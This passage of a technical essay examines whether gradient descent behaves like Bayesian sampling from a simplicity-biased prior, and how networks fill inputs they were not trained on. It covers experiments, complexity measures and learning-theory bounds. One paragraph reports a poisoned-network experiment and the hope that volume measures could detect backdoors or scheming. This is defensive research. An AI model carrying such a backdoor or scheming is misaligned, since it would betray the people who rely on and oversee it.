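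With a batch size of 128, the error rate was 1.02% for RMSprop, 1.23% for Adadelta and 2.63% for Adagrad. Adam and Adagrad gave very similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Training with Adam for 64 more epochs after the network first fit the training data perfectly lowered the error rate from 2.20% to 1.73% and brought the function probabilities closer to the sampler's.

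Mingard and colleagues call these second-order effects, which is fair if the question is why networks generalise at all. But a factor of ten can matter for predicting which of two completions a network will choose. If sampling makes one completion five times as likely as the other, a tenfold shift could make the other more likely.

They also tried an idealised version of gradient descent, with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small steps. Its average error was 1.69%, between those of SGD and the sampler, but it missed functions that carry about a third of SGD's probability. Methods with similar test scores can therefore differ in which functions they find.

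### Whole functions of seven bits

The most useful experiment here, from an appendix by Mingard and colleagues, covers complete functions and doesn't rely on an infinitely wide network. They returned to the seven-bit network with two hidden layers of 40 units and trained it with SGD on 32 of the 128 inputs. They also drew 10^10 random parameter settings and kept those that fit the same 32 inputs. They treated two functions as the same only if their outputs matched on all 128 inputs. The probability of SGD finding a function was correlated with its probability under random sampling, and the two were similar in size. With cross-entropy loss, SGD found the most likely functions about twice as often as random sampling did.

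This confirms an earlier comparison on seven-bit functions in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018). That comparison relied on the Gaussian-process approximation, and the paper also mentions possible signs that SGD sometimes differs from random sampling.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about missing blocks. The researchers chose the 32 training inputs at random, so the gaps were scattered. They also chose target functions that random networks produce fairly often, because otherwise too few sampled networks would have fitted the training data. This ruled out simple functions that random networks almost never compute, which seem to include the product of two bits. So we don't know from this experiment whether SGD would find such a function as rarely as sampling does.

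The image and text experiments used at most 100 test inputs, drawn from the same source as the training inputs. Larger test sets quickly become impractical, since doubling the size roughly squares the number of runs needed. None of these experiments compared SGD with sampling on a block of inputs left out of training.

### Networks that learn their own features

Five years later, the first author asked again whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler and gave a more qualified answer: "Depends on the neural network" (Mingard, 2025, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, doctoral thesis).

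The last layer of a network takes a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the input. The Gaussian-process approximation describes infinitely wide networks, where the random starting weights fix the features and training only changes how the last layer combines them. Mingard writes that for SGD to match this approximation, the weights in all the earlier layers must stay close to their starting values. Very wide networks with standard settings behave like this, but many practical networks don't. In one experiment in the thesis, a convolutional network needed about 1,000 features to fit MNIST when the features were random and frozen, but only 20 when training could change them.

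Mingard then compared a convolutional network with its Gaussian-process counterpart on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Their overall scores were within 1.4 percentage points, but they succeeded on different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the photographs about 75% of the time, while the trained network misclassified them only about 5% of the time. Mingard concludes that the prior P(f) is not enough to explain generalisation once networks learn features.

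In a second experiment, the two methods gave different results without any feature learning. It used tanh networks with large starting weights, which have almost no preference for simple functions. With the largest starting weights, individual sampled networks got 41.0% of MNIST test images wrong, and trained ones got 9.81% wrong. But a majority vote over many sampled networks would get only about 10% wrong. Each sampled network is the shared average plus a lot of random noise, and gradient descent seems to find the average without most of the noise.

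This counts against premise 2, but it doesn't weaken the conclusion. A typical random draw from this posterior fills the untrained inputs messily, while SGD fills them much more cleanly. In this case SGD adds a bias toward orderly completions, and the prior has hardly any such bias.

### Drawing networks until one fits

With very small training sets, researchers can skip the approximation and sample real networks. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) did this by "guess-and-check", drawing random parameters until a network labelled every training example correctly. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's and concluded that generalisation doesn't depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. The underlying idea is the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that networks that generalise well occupy far more of parameter space than networks that fit the data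 but generalise badly.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) found that the near-tie came from how the networks were initialised. They trained 2,000 small convolutional networks to tell the digit 0 from the digit 7 using 16 images, and found another 2,000 by guess-and-check. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, SGD scored 83.6% on test images and guess-and-check 82.8%. Those weights are unusually large, which makes the network's outputs large. As soon as the network classifies every training image correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients nearly vanish and training stalls. With standard starting weights, SGD scored 96.3%. Guess-and-check's score didn't change, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU layer doesn't change the predicted labels.

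They also ran SGD starting from networks that guess-and-check had found, which already had perfect training scores. Test accuracy went up in almost all cases, so here SGD moves through the region of perfect fit towards functions that do better on the test data. Those functions occupy only a small part of the region.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks, using three architectures and images from both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Widening the networks improved SGD's test accuracy but left guess-and-check's roughly unchanged, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess-and-check worse and made SGD either worse or no better. They attribute that effect to the architecture, and don't claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful.

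Peleg and Hein's results are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues. The compute needed for guessing grows exponentially with the number of examples, so Peleg and Hein used a few dozen images at most. Mingard and colleagues used 10,000 in most of their image experiments, and they also found a weaker match with less data. Nobody can run guess-and-check on 10,000 images to see whether the gap closes. The small-data results may well be the better guide to a missing block, where the training data provide no direct evidence.

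### A proof about random networks that fit

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that random selection can generalise with no help from an optimiser. They consider a ReLU network with D layers of W units each, and draw its weights uniformly from those that fit n training examples. Suppose a much smaller network, with d layers of w units, could produce the true labels. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network is wrong is at most about

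w·d·W·D / n,

leaving out constants and logarithms. The large network has about W²D weights. If W is 1,000, D is 10, w is 10 and d is 2, the numerator is 200,000, compared with 10 million weights.

The proof is a version of the redundancy argument for simple functions. Fixing the weights that lead into w units in each layer, roughly wWD weights in total, embeds the small network in the large one and leaves all the other weights free. Because weights are real numbers, an exact value has probability zero, so Madhow and Wang let each fixed weight vary within a narrow range and show that the small network still gives nearly the same outputs. This step introduces the extra factor of d.

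The result extends to training sets with some wrong labels, which the random network has to fit along with the correct ones. If a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, the error can be as high as about Wε, where W is the network's width, even with plenty of data and many layers. For a network 1,000 units wide, this bound guarantees nothing unless fewer than about one label in 1,000 is wrong.

The theorem applies to randomly selected networks, so it doesn't show that SGD behaves the same way. It also measures error only on inputs from the training distribution, so it puts no limit on what the random network does in a missing block.

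### The volume around a trained network

For larger networks, researchers can try to measure volume directly. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start from the trained weights, move in a random direction until the network's outputs have changed by more than a small set amount, and record the distance. They repeat this in many directions to calculate the volume of the surrounding region where the network behaves almost identically. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate that random initialisation would land in this region about once in 10^360,000,000 draws.

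These estimates are very uncertain. In a space with millions of dimensions, a few unusually long directions contribute nearly all the volume, and random directions almost always miss them, so the simplest estimate is probably too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improve on it by favouring directions in which the loss is flatter, but they don't know how close their estimate is to the true volume.

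Comparisons between networks may be more reliable. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally and "poisoned" another by rewarding bad performance on held-out images, much as Goldstein and colleagues had done. Both did well on the ordinary training images. The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, but by the end it had the smaller one, as the volume hypothesis predicts. The difference appeared even when they measured volume using only clean training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. The measurement on trained inputs therefore revealed something about behaviour on other inputs, and they hope similar methods could one day help detect backdoors or scheming.

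Scherlis and Belrose still think SGD probably doesn't sample exactly from the posterior. Within a single valley of the loss, gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than along shallow ones, so the final weights don't follow the posterior distribution. They find a weaker hypothesis more plausible, that the chance of ending up in a given valley is proportional to the valley's volume. Their estimates can't confirm this, because they measure the volume of the valley and not the volume of the starting points from which training leads into it. They suggest measuring the volume of the starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which would test the hypothesis much more directly, but they have not yet done so.

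## What it means for a whole function to be simple

Premise 1 is about which functions random networks favour, and premise 4 is about which completion is simplest. They support the same conclusion only if "simple" means the same thing in both. Researchers tested premise 1 mostly with compression scores, whereas premise 4 sounds plausible mainly because coherent policies can be stated briefly in English. To define "simple", we have to choose a language for the descriptions, specify which inputs they must cover, and decide whether computing time counts.

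### Three completions, four measures

Take the missing block again. Each input is seven bits written as +1 or −1, training covers only the 64 inputs whose first bit x₁ is +1, and the label is always the second bit x₂. Three short rules fit:

- *Copy* returns x₂ everywhere.
- *Product* returns x₁x₂.
- *Constant* returns x₂ when x₁ is +1, and −1 otherwise.

The table scores each rule on four measures, with lower scores meaning simpler rules: the number of AND, OR and NOT gates needed to compute it; the number of terms when it is written as a sum of products of bits; the number of pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and get different outputs; and the entropy of its outputs, which is 1 for an even split between +1 and −1 and lower for an uneven one.

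| Rule | Gates | Terms | Neighbours that differ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Copy* | 0 | 1 | 64 | 1 |
| *Product* | 4 | 1 | 128 | 1 |
| *Constant* | 1 | 4 | 64 | 0.81 |

*Constant* needs four terms because its formula is (x₁x₂ + x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2. *Copy* is simplest or tied for simplest on three measures, but *constant* has the lowest entropy, and the theorem about perceptrons showed that random networks favour low entropy. *Product* is simpler than *constant* if we count terms but more complex if we count gates. The gate count also depends on which gates are available, since adding one that tests whether two bits are equal would cut *product* from four gates to one.

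### The constant that separates two languages

Kolmogorov complexity is the standard attempt to escape this. Fix a universal machine U, meaning one that can run any program. Then

K_U(f) = the length in bits of the shortest program p such that U, given p and x, returns f(x) for every x.

Any program for another universal machine V runs on U if we put an interpreter for V in front of it. So K_U(f) ≤ K_V(f) + c, where c is the length of the interpreter and doesn't depend on f. This is the *invariance theorem*. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) takes it to mean that the value of K(f) does not essentially depend on the choice of machine.

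The complexities that two fixed machines assign to an object differ by at most a constant. Ignoring that constant is fair for very long strings, because the two complexities per symbol converge as the strings grow. But Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff induction* that for one given object, the choice of machine can change the complexity by any amount.

We can see how with a table T of 128 coin flips, one for each seven-bit input. A machine V reads the first bit of its program. If that bit is 1, V looks up the answer in T. If it is 0, V runs the rest of the program as U would. On V, T has a one-bit program, and every other function's shortest program is at most one bit longer than on U. On U, the shortest program for T is almost certainly about 128 bits long. The constant c is also about 128 bits, because an interpreter for V on U has to contain T, and no function of seven bits needs a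 description much longer than that. So for functions this small, the theorem rules out almost nothing. The theorem doesn't distinguish contrived machines like V from natural ones.

Even with the machine fixed, someone has to choose how to encode the objects as bits. *Cognitive Thermometers* (2026), a paper on the complexity of words like "all" and "most", argues that the constant only moves the arbitrary choice from the description language to this encoding, and that the encoding strongly affects what the measure predicts.

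### What the stand-ins measure

No procedure computes K, but we can compute upper bounds that approach it. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) describes the basic method, which is to run all programs in parallel and keep the shortest one found so far that produces the target. The target's compressed length plus the length of the decompressor is also an upper bound, so Lempel-Ziv scores can be far above K but not far below it.

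Compression-based estimates of a function's complexity are too high whenever the regularity isn't a repeated pattern, as with the digits of π. They also depend on the order in which the experimenter lists the inputs. If the 128 seven-bit inputs are in the usual order, "return the last bit" gives the output string 010101…, which compresses well. If they are in a fixed scrambled order, the same function gives a string with no visible pattern.

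A reader raised a similar objection in the comments on *Why Neural Networks Generalise*, a blog post by Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard on this research. The reader added that most real inputs, such as images, are points in a continuous space, and that converting them to bit strings throws away the distances between them. Skalse replied that most complexity measures roughly agree about most objects, so a pattern that holds under several of them probably holds under the right one too. The reader answered that this argument works only if the objects stay the same, and converting the inputs to bit strings changes them.

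Skalse's reply seems good enough for the claim that random networks favour functions that are simple in some broad sense, because most tables look much like a series of coin flips and are complex by any sensible measure. It doesn't help much with comparing particular completions. The three rules in the table above are all simple, but their order depends on which measure is used.

For photographs, researchers counted how many lie close to one with a different label. This measures smoothness, and the "neighbours that differ" column is a version of it for bits. Smooth functions usually have short descriptions, but some functions with short descriptions, such as parity, are not smooth. Another commenter on Skalse's post thought that smoothness was the kind of simplicity that mattered for networks, and that a bias towards it would mainly help with interpolation. If so, evidence from smoothness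 supports the argument much more strongly when the gaps are scattered, so that every untrained input has trained neighbours, than when a whole block of inputs is missing.

### When probability itself is the measure

Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity", which calls a hypothesis simple because it is probable, corresponds to a measure that fits networks perfectly:

L(f) = −log₂ P(f).

The negative base-2 logarithm of f's prior probability is within about a bit of the length of f's code word in the coding argument. Defining complexity this way makes premise 1 true by definition for any prior. Under a flat prior, every Boolean function of seven bits has a complexity of 128 bits. Under a prior that gives half its probability to one table filled in by coin flips, that table has a complexity of one bit, and we would have to call it the simplest function.

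Sterkenburg writes in *Solomonoff induction* that something is simple only relative to a code, just as it is probable only relative to a distribution.

L(f) is still useful because the difference between two completions' values of L gives the odds between them under random sampling. But to predict L without measuring it, we need to relate it to something we can measure independently. The coding argument proves that a function with a small L also has a short program, up to a constant. The converse fails in known cases, where a function has a short program but a large L. Skalse's example is a network that has to copy a binary number from its inputs to its outputs. The program is trivial, but a fully connected network has no short way to express "output n equals input n" for all n at once. According to Skalse, such a network trained only on odd numbers doesn't reliably copy even ones.

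### The objection that simplicity has no theorem behind it

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, argue that the appeal to simplicity draws its authority from an older theory about something else.

Statistical learning theory, the older theory, proves guarantees about collections of functions. Suppose a learner must choose from a list of a million functions and sees 200 examples drawn independently from the same distribution as the test inputs. A function that is wrong on 10% of inputs fits all 200 examples with probability 0.9^200, or about 7 × 10^−10. Even if all million functions are that bad, the chance that any of them fits is below one in 1,000. So a function from the list that fits is almost certainly wrong on less than 10% of inputs. The only property of the list that this calculation uses is its length, so the guarantee would be just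 as strong if every function on it were a table filled in by coin flips.

Large networks don't get this guarantee, because the collection of functions they can learn is too big. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks can fit photographs with random labels. Newer explanations therefore say that, among the functions that fit, networks learn ones that are individually simple. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that these explanations use the word "simplicity" in place of the theorem behind the guarantee. They say that the simplicity of a single function depends on the encoding, and that they know of no theorem that ties it to good prediction.

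The nearest thing to such a theorem is a family of results called PAC-Bayes compression bounds, which do apply to single networks and give meaningful numbers. But these bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are compressible under a prior chosen in advance, and whether they are depends on the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to justify the assumption:

- The world is simple. They find this too strong to assume in general. One could cite the success of machine learning as evidence for it, but then it can't also explain that success.
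- The data are simple, because people collect and label data in ways that leave simple patterns in them.
- Simplicity is a good assumption in particular domains. Batterman and Woodward, for instance, argue that photographs have a special statistical structure that deep networks are suited to find. Sterkenburg and colleagues call this something of a retreat, since it gives up on a general principle.

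The argument from simplicity doesn't need a theorem linking simplicity to correct prediction, because it concludes only that networks fill untrained inputs coherently, and a coherent completion can be wrong. The hopeful version does need something like that theorem, because it assumes that the intended behaviour is the short rule behind the data. The point about encodings affects both versions, since a critic can always ask in which language a coherent policy is simple. Only the network's own language, L(f), determines what random sampling finds, and for large networks the existing volume estimates are far too rough to show how long any particular policy is in that language.

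### Which inputs the description has to cover

L(f) also depends on what counts as the same function. The seven-bit experiments compared outputs on all 128 inputs, while the image experiments compared labels on 100 test images. Two networks that agree on those 100 images may disagree on another, so comparing more inputs can split one function into several. *Deep Neural Networks are biased, at initialisation, towards simple functions* explains that if we compare raw numerical outputs over every possible input, parameter settings and functions match roughly one to one. The match isn't exact because different parameters can still give the same outputs, for example when two hidden units are swapped. Most of this redundancy appears once we record only the network's final decisions.

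A third option is to weight inputs by how often they occur in training. *Singular learning theory*, which Sumio Watanabe developed, does this. (It shares its initials with statistical learning theory but is a different subject.) It treats a network as a Bayesian learner and defines an average error

L̄(w) = Σ q(x) · D(x, w), summed over inputs x,

where q(x) is the probability of x in the training distribution and D(x, w) measures how far the network with parameters w is from the true label probabilities at x. Let V(ε) be the share of parameter space where L̄(w) is below ε. As ε shrinks, −log₂ V(ε) grows roughly like λ · log₂(1/ε). The number λ is the *learning coefficient*, and each halving of the tolerance costs λ more bits. If a model has d parameters and all of them matter, λ is d/2. Redundant parameters make it smaller. With enough data, the posterior concentrates where λ is lowest.

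In the missing block, q(x) is zero for all 64 withheld inputs, so *copy*, *product* and *constant* all have an average error of zero and count as the same solution. A parameter that affects only the outputs on withheld inputs counts as redundant. A low λ is therefore a sign of simplicity only on the trained inputs.

Researchers who use the theory know that good performance on the training set doesn't determine how a network behaves on other inputs. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, conclude from this that standard testing can't give enough assurance of safety. The theory doesn't guarantee that measurements on trained inputs will carry information about behavior on other inputs, but they can. Scherlis and Belrose, for example, found a smaller volume around their poisoned network using only clean images.

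Skalse also objects in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that λ depends on how the parameters produce the function, so it needn't track program length. He gives the example of a toy machine that learns polynomials and supposedly favours complicated ones. Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, wasn't sure about that example but accepted the general point. Program length measures how much information it takes to specify a function outright, whereas λ measures how much more it takes to refine a nearly correct network a little further. Skalse and Murfet both expect program length and λ to be related in real networks.

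### A bound that covers every input

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) replaces the average with a condition on all inputs and proves a bound on prediction errors that holds for any sequence of inputs.

The learner starts by treating all parameter settings in some large box as equally likely. At each step n, it sees an input X_n, predicts the label, and then learns the true label Y_n. The network with parameters w gives label Y probability f_w(Y|X) on input X. If the learner gives the true label probability p, its error is −log₂ p bits, so the error is one bit when p is 50% and about ten bits when p is 0.1%.

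1. The learner predicts with a weighted average of all the networks, where each one's weight depends on how well it predicted the earlier labels.
2. Multiply the probabilities that the learner gave to the true labels at steps 1 to N. The weights cancel, and the product equals the plain average, over the whole box, of f_w(Y₁|X₁) × … × f_w(Y_N|X_N).
3. Choose any reference network w*. Collect all the settings w for which log₂ f_w(Y|X) is within ε of log₂ f_w*(Y|X), for every possible input and label. Call their share of the box 2^(−C).
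4. The average in step 2 is at least what these settings alone contribute, which is at least 2^(−C) × 2^(−Nε) times the reference network's own product.
5. Take −log₂ of both sides:

total error of the learner ≤ total error of w* + Nε + C.

C is the number of bits needed to locate the reference function in parameter space, and ε is a tolerance we can choose freely. Without a tolerance, C could be infinite, since parameters are real numbers. Bushnaq treats the labels as random and averages over them, which gives a bound of the same form. The proof makes no assumption about where the inputs come from, so they could switch from outdoor photographs to indoor ones halfway through, because step 3 requires agreement on both.

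Requiring agreement on all inputs makes C larger than requiring agreement on average over the training distribution, because fewer parameter settings qualify. The corrected version of *From SLT to AIT* leaves open how much larger C tends to be in practice. If some inputs will never occur, such as images above a certain brightness, we can drop them from step 3, which may make C smaller.

For functions that answer yes or no with certainty, we can set ε to zero, so C is L(f) over all inputs. The proof doesn't require a preference for simple functions. It also works for a flat prior, where C is 128 for every function of seven bits and the bound allows one bit of error on each of the 128 inputs, the same as guessing. *Solomonoff induction* contains the general theorem: a Bayesian average never does worse than one of its members by more than −log₂ of that member's starting weight. So Bushnaq's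 bound guarantees good predictions if a function that predicts well takes up a large share of parameter space. Whether one does depends on the problem, so the bound doesn't answer the objection from Sterkenburg and colleagues.

### Where the errors can fall

The bound limits the total error but not when the errors happen. Suppose the reference network is perfect, C is 1,000 bits and the tolerance is negligible. The learner receives a million inputs from the training distribution and then 500 from a new region. The average error is at most about 0.001 bits per input, but the bound still permits almost no error on the first million and two bits on each of the 500 new inputs. Two bits of error means giving the true label a probability of 25%, which is worse than tossing a coin.

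Usually the learner uses up part of the allowance during training, and we can work out what is left. If f is a yes-or-no function that fits the training set S, then training costs −log₂ P(S) bits, which leaves

−log₂ P(f) + log₂ P(S) = −log₂ P(f|S).

The remaining allowance is the number of bits needed to single out f among the functions that fit the training set S. So for the untrained inputs, the bound depends on how much probability the posterior P(f|S) assigns to the right completion.

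The bound also requires the learner to get the true label after every prediction. Suppose that after training on the 64 inputs, *product* has 90% of the posterior and *copy* has 10%, and that *copy* is correct. The two disagree on every withheld input. On the first one, the learner gives the true label a probability of 10%, an error of 3.3 bits. The label then rules out *product*, and the learner makes no more errors. Its total error on the block is therefore 3.3 bits, which is the most the bound allows.

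If the learner stops updating after training, as a deployed model with fixed weights does, its loss is 3.3 bits on each of the 64 inputs, or 213 bits in total. A single network drawn from the posterior and deployed instead of the average has a 90% chance of being wrong on the whole block. Bushnaq's theorem holds for inputs outside the training distribution, but it assumes that someone keeps correcting the learner on those inputs.

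### Whether networks behave like programs

Bushnaq wanted to compare networks with Solomonoff induction, which is Bayesian learning over all computer programs. The redundancy argument for random parameters also works for random programs, so the same proof gives the bound with program length in place of C. Switching to another computer adds the length of an interpreter to the program length. If programs have a time limit t, the new computer may also need a somewhat longer limit, on the order of t log t.

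Bushnaq asks whether switching between programs and networks is just as cheap, and states two conjectures.

- Conjecture 1: a learner that uses programs predicts as well as one that uses networks, apart from a fixed cost for describing the network's architecture and some rounding error.
- Conjecture 2: a learner that uses networks predicts as well as one that uses programs, apart from a fixed cost for building a computer inside the network.

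If both conjectures were true, using networks instead of programs would be almost like changing programming languages. Bushnaq guesses that something like Conjecture 1 holds, since a computer can simulate a network. The argument from simplicity depends more on Conjecture 2. We would like to know that a policy with a short program gets a decent share of parameter space, and Conjecture 1 doesn't imply this.

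Bushnaq thinks Conjecture 2 is false in general. In the proof, a "network" can be any family of functions with adjustable parameters, including polynomials, and a random polynomial probably doesn't behave much like a random program. The conjecture might hold for architectures that can simulate a computer, such as transformers that write out intermediate steps (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. Bushnaq tried to prove it for these architectures but got stuck.

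A comment under *From SLT to AIT* explains the problem. If the network stores a short program in its weights, many neurons are left over, and they must not disturb the calculation. A very negative constant term keeps a spare neuron switched off and lets its other weights take almost any value, but every restriction on a spare weight still shrinks the function's share of parameter space. The proof then guarantees a share of 2 to the minus some multiple of the program's length, with a factor above 1. If the factor were 1.5, a 1,000-bit program would be guaranteed a share of only 2^(−1,500) instead of 2^(−1,000), ignoring a fixed amount in the exponent.

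The evidence so far doesn't settle the conjecture. The simple function that never came up in 10^8 random draws has a probability low enough to imply a penalty of at least 25 bits or so, but the fixed number of bits needed to specify a simulated computer could easily account for that. Musat's theorem in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* covers only the *smallest* weights that compute a function, in transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly. Musat's preliminary work suggests that the full posterior over weights, under ordinary priors such as a Gaussian, probably does not match the posterior over programs. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) connects transformer weights to programs with a provable guarantee. As Musat describes it, the result uses a prior over weights chosen for the purpose, so it shows that a suitable prior exists but not that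 networks have it by default.

### Short programs that take too long

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a function can have a short program and still be hard for a network to compute. Suppose a function takes 1,000 bits, applies a simple scrambling step a billion times and returns the first bit. Its program is short, since writing "a billion" takes only 30 bits. But a network with 100 layers does only 100 rounds of computation, so unless there is a shortcut, each layer would have to do ten million of the steps. If the input had only seven bits, the network could instead store all 128 answers, but its description would then be as long as the table of answers, even though a short program exists.

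For a network of fixed depth, circuit size may be a better measure of simplicity than program length. A program can repeat a ten-gate step 1,000 times with almost no extra length, while a circuit without loops needs 10,000 gates. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* mentions a proof by Jacot (2025) that, for one type of network, the smallest weights that can approximate a function are closely related to the size of the smallest circuit that can approximate it. Skalse expects fully connected networks to favour functions with small circuits, or something very close to that, but calls this a guess that should be checked.

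One compromise, which goes back to Levin, adds the base-2 logarithm of the running time to the program's length in bits. On this measure, a 100-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps scores 140. A 128-bit table that takes about 2^7 steps to search scores about 135, so it counts as simpler than the program even though it is longer.

The time available also depends on how people use the network. An ordinary transformer can't run arbitrary programs, because its depth is fixed, but it can if it applies its layers in a loop or writes out a chain of thought. A model that must answer at once may therefore be unable to implement a policy that works out each action from an objective, though the same policy may be fairly simple for that model when it can reason first.

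Finding a short program takes time too. In *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*, a discussion between Lucius Bushnaq, Kaarel and Dmitry, Bushnaq again treats parameter settings as programs. Kaarel's counterexample is the task of working out which input bits a parity function uses, which linear algebra solves easily but networks struggle with. Dmitry adds that gradient descent provably can't find the most compressed solution to parity, because it needs a path of small improvements from a typical starting point to the answer, and no such path exists. Bushnaq agrees and describes the original picture as deliberately simplified. Dmitry thinks a network that already had some concept of language and logic could still learn parity, but by a roundabout route to a less compressed solution.

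## One coherent completion against the sum of all incoherent ones

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity, and the simplest completion were also the most probable single one, training might still almost never produce it. For example, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we toss it 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads. That sequence is 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But about 10^28 sequences have exactly 60 heads, and their combined probability is 8%, compared with 6.5 × 10^−23 for all heads.

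A missing block of 64 inputs has about 2^64 incoherent completions. To predict how training will fill the block, we have to compare the coherent completion with all the incoherent ones combined.

### Total probability at each level of complexity

There are 2^K strings of K bits, so the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, and about half of all functions sit at the very top of the range. If each function of complexity K has a prior probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel:

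P(K) = Σ P(f), summed over functions f of complexity K, ≈ 2^K × 2^(−K) = a constant.

P(K) is the *prior over complexity*. When it is flat, a random draw is equally likely to have any level of complexity.

In their 2025 study of seven-bit functions, Mingard and colleagues estimated P(K) from 10^8 random draws of a ten-layer tanh network, using the Lempel-Ziv score as K. The curve was nearly flat when the weights had a standard deviation of 1, but rose steeply towards complex functions when the standard deviation was 8. Most levels of a flat curve collect many draws, so sampling error affects this measurement less than it affects estimates of the probabilities of individual rare functions. The Lempel-Ziv score is known to distort the scale by stretching out the top of the range. In the supplement, they repeated the measurement with entropy and with the length of a logical formula. The curves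 changed in detail, but the large-weight network was still much closer to picking tables at random than the small-weight one.

A flat P(K) means that complex functions don't take up nearly all of the probability, so a modest amount of training data can determine whether simple or complex functions are more likely. It doesn't mean that a typical random network is simple. If the curve were exactly flat, half of all draws would land in the upper half of the complexity range, even though the most common individual functions are the simplest ones.

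### What networks found from half of the table

Mingard and colleagues then trained each kind of network 1,000 times on 64 of the 128 inputs, with new starting weights and a new random choice of inputs each time. They recorded the whole function each run ended on. With a standard deviation of 1, the most common result was usually simpler than the target function. With a standard deviation of 8, the networks usually ended on functions more complex than the target, because SGD didn't offset the large number of complex functions.

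The prior over complexity was enough to predict these results fairly well. The formula is

P(K|S) ∝ P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m,

where m is the number of training inputs and ε_K is the share of the whole table on which the best functions of complexity K disagree with the target. A function that is wrong on a share ε of the table gets m randomly chosen inputs right with a probability of about (1 − ε)^m. The researchers call this a crude approximation, but it matched the trained networks for simple, intermediate and complex targets.

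The formula works only because the training inputs were chosen at random. If the training set were a fixed half of the inputs, a function that was right on all of that half and wrong on all the rest would have an ε of 0.5, but it would be certain to fit every training example.

Another of their experiments comes closer to comparing the simple completions with the sum of all the others. With 100 training inputs, 28 entries of the table remain open, which leaves 2^28 completions, few enough to list. The researchers discarded every learned function above a complexity limit and measured the error on the 28 open entries as they raised the limit. For a learner that picks completions uniformly, the error grew steadily because complex completions came to dominate. For the network with a standard deviation of 1, the error hardly changed once the limit had passed the target's complexity, so all the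 complex completions together had little probability. In 10,000 samples this network never produced a solution with a complexity score above about 70, and the network with a standard deviation of 8 never produced one below about 70.

Nobody can list the completions for images, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko found a way to see what a typical one looks like. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* they used networks of about 76,000 weights or more, each either +1 or −1. A random walk through the weight settings steers away from combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How hard it has to steer away from a combination shows how many settings share it. For their basic network on MNIST digits, the results were:

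| Training images | Test accuracy, typical random network that fits | Test accuracy, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% |

The number of settings falls off very quickly on either side of the typical accuracy, and more quickly with more training images. Gradient descent routinely finds networks that are more accurate than the typical one, which a random draw would almost never do. Its advantage shrank with more data in most, but not all, of the paper's comparisons. These results cover part of the range of training set sizes between the guess-and-check experiments, which used a few dozen images at most, and the comparisons that used 10,000. The test digits came from the same source as the training digits, so these results concern scattered gaps, as the seven-bit results do.

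### A derivation from an idealised prior

We can derive what the theory implies for a missing block, though this is not a measurement. The derivation below assumes that P(f) is exactly proportional to 2^(−K(f)).

Let k be the number of bits needed to describe the rule that the training data follow, u the number of untrained inputs, and d the number of bits needed to specify where the trained region ends. Describing a change of behaviour also requires an instruction such as "on these inputs, do something else", which takes a constant number of bits, c.

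1. The rule applied everywhere has weight 2^(−k).
2. A random filling needs k bits for the rule on the trained inputs, d bits for the boundary and u bits to list the outputs beyond it. Leaving c aside for now, its weight is 2^(−(k+d+u)).
3. There are 2^u such fillings. Together they weigh 2^u × 2^(−(k+d+u)) = 2^(−(k+d)).

The size of the untrained region cancels out. Doubling it makes each filling far less probable but increases the number of fillings by exactly the factor needed to compensate. So the boundary reduces the total probability of the incoherent completions, but their randomness does not. When we include c again, all the random fillings together are 2^(−(d+c)) times as probable as the coherent completion.

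This is a special case of a standard result about random programs. Let M(x) be the probability that a universal computer, fed with coin flips as its program, produces an output that starts with x. According to a theorem in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*,

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ρ)) × ρ(x)

for any random process ρ that a computer can approximate from below, where K(ρ) is the length of the description of the process. "Follow the rule on the trained inputs and flip coins elsewhere" is such a process, and its description takes k + d + c bits. The outcomes of the coin flips add nothing to K(ρ).

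The proof in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows why. Every program for their universal computer consists of an index, which selects a machine, followed by input for that machine. Suppose the index selects a machine that applies the rule to the trained inputs and copies the rest of its program into the remaining outputs. Each continuation of the program then gives one filling, so a random program only has to begin with that index to produce one of them. Mixing over all programs is therefore the same as mixing over all random processes. Textbooks, including Li and Vitányi's, already had this equivalence up to constant factors, and the paper proves that the two constructions define exactly the same class of priors.

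Sterkenburg points out in *Solomonoff induction* that choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the weights in the mixture. So the same boundary could take more or fewer bits to describe on a different machine.

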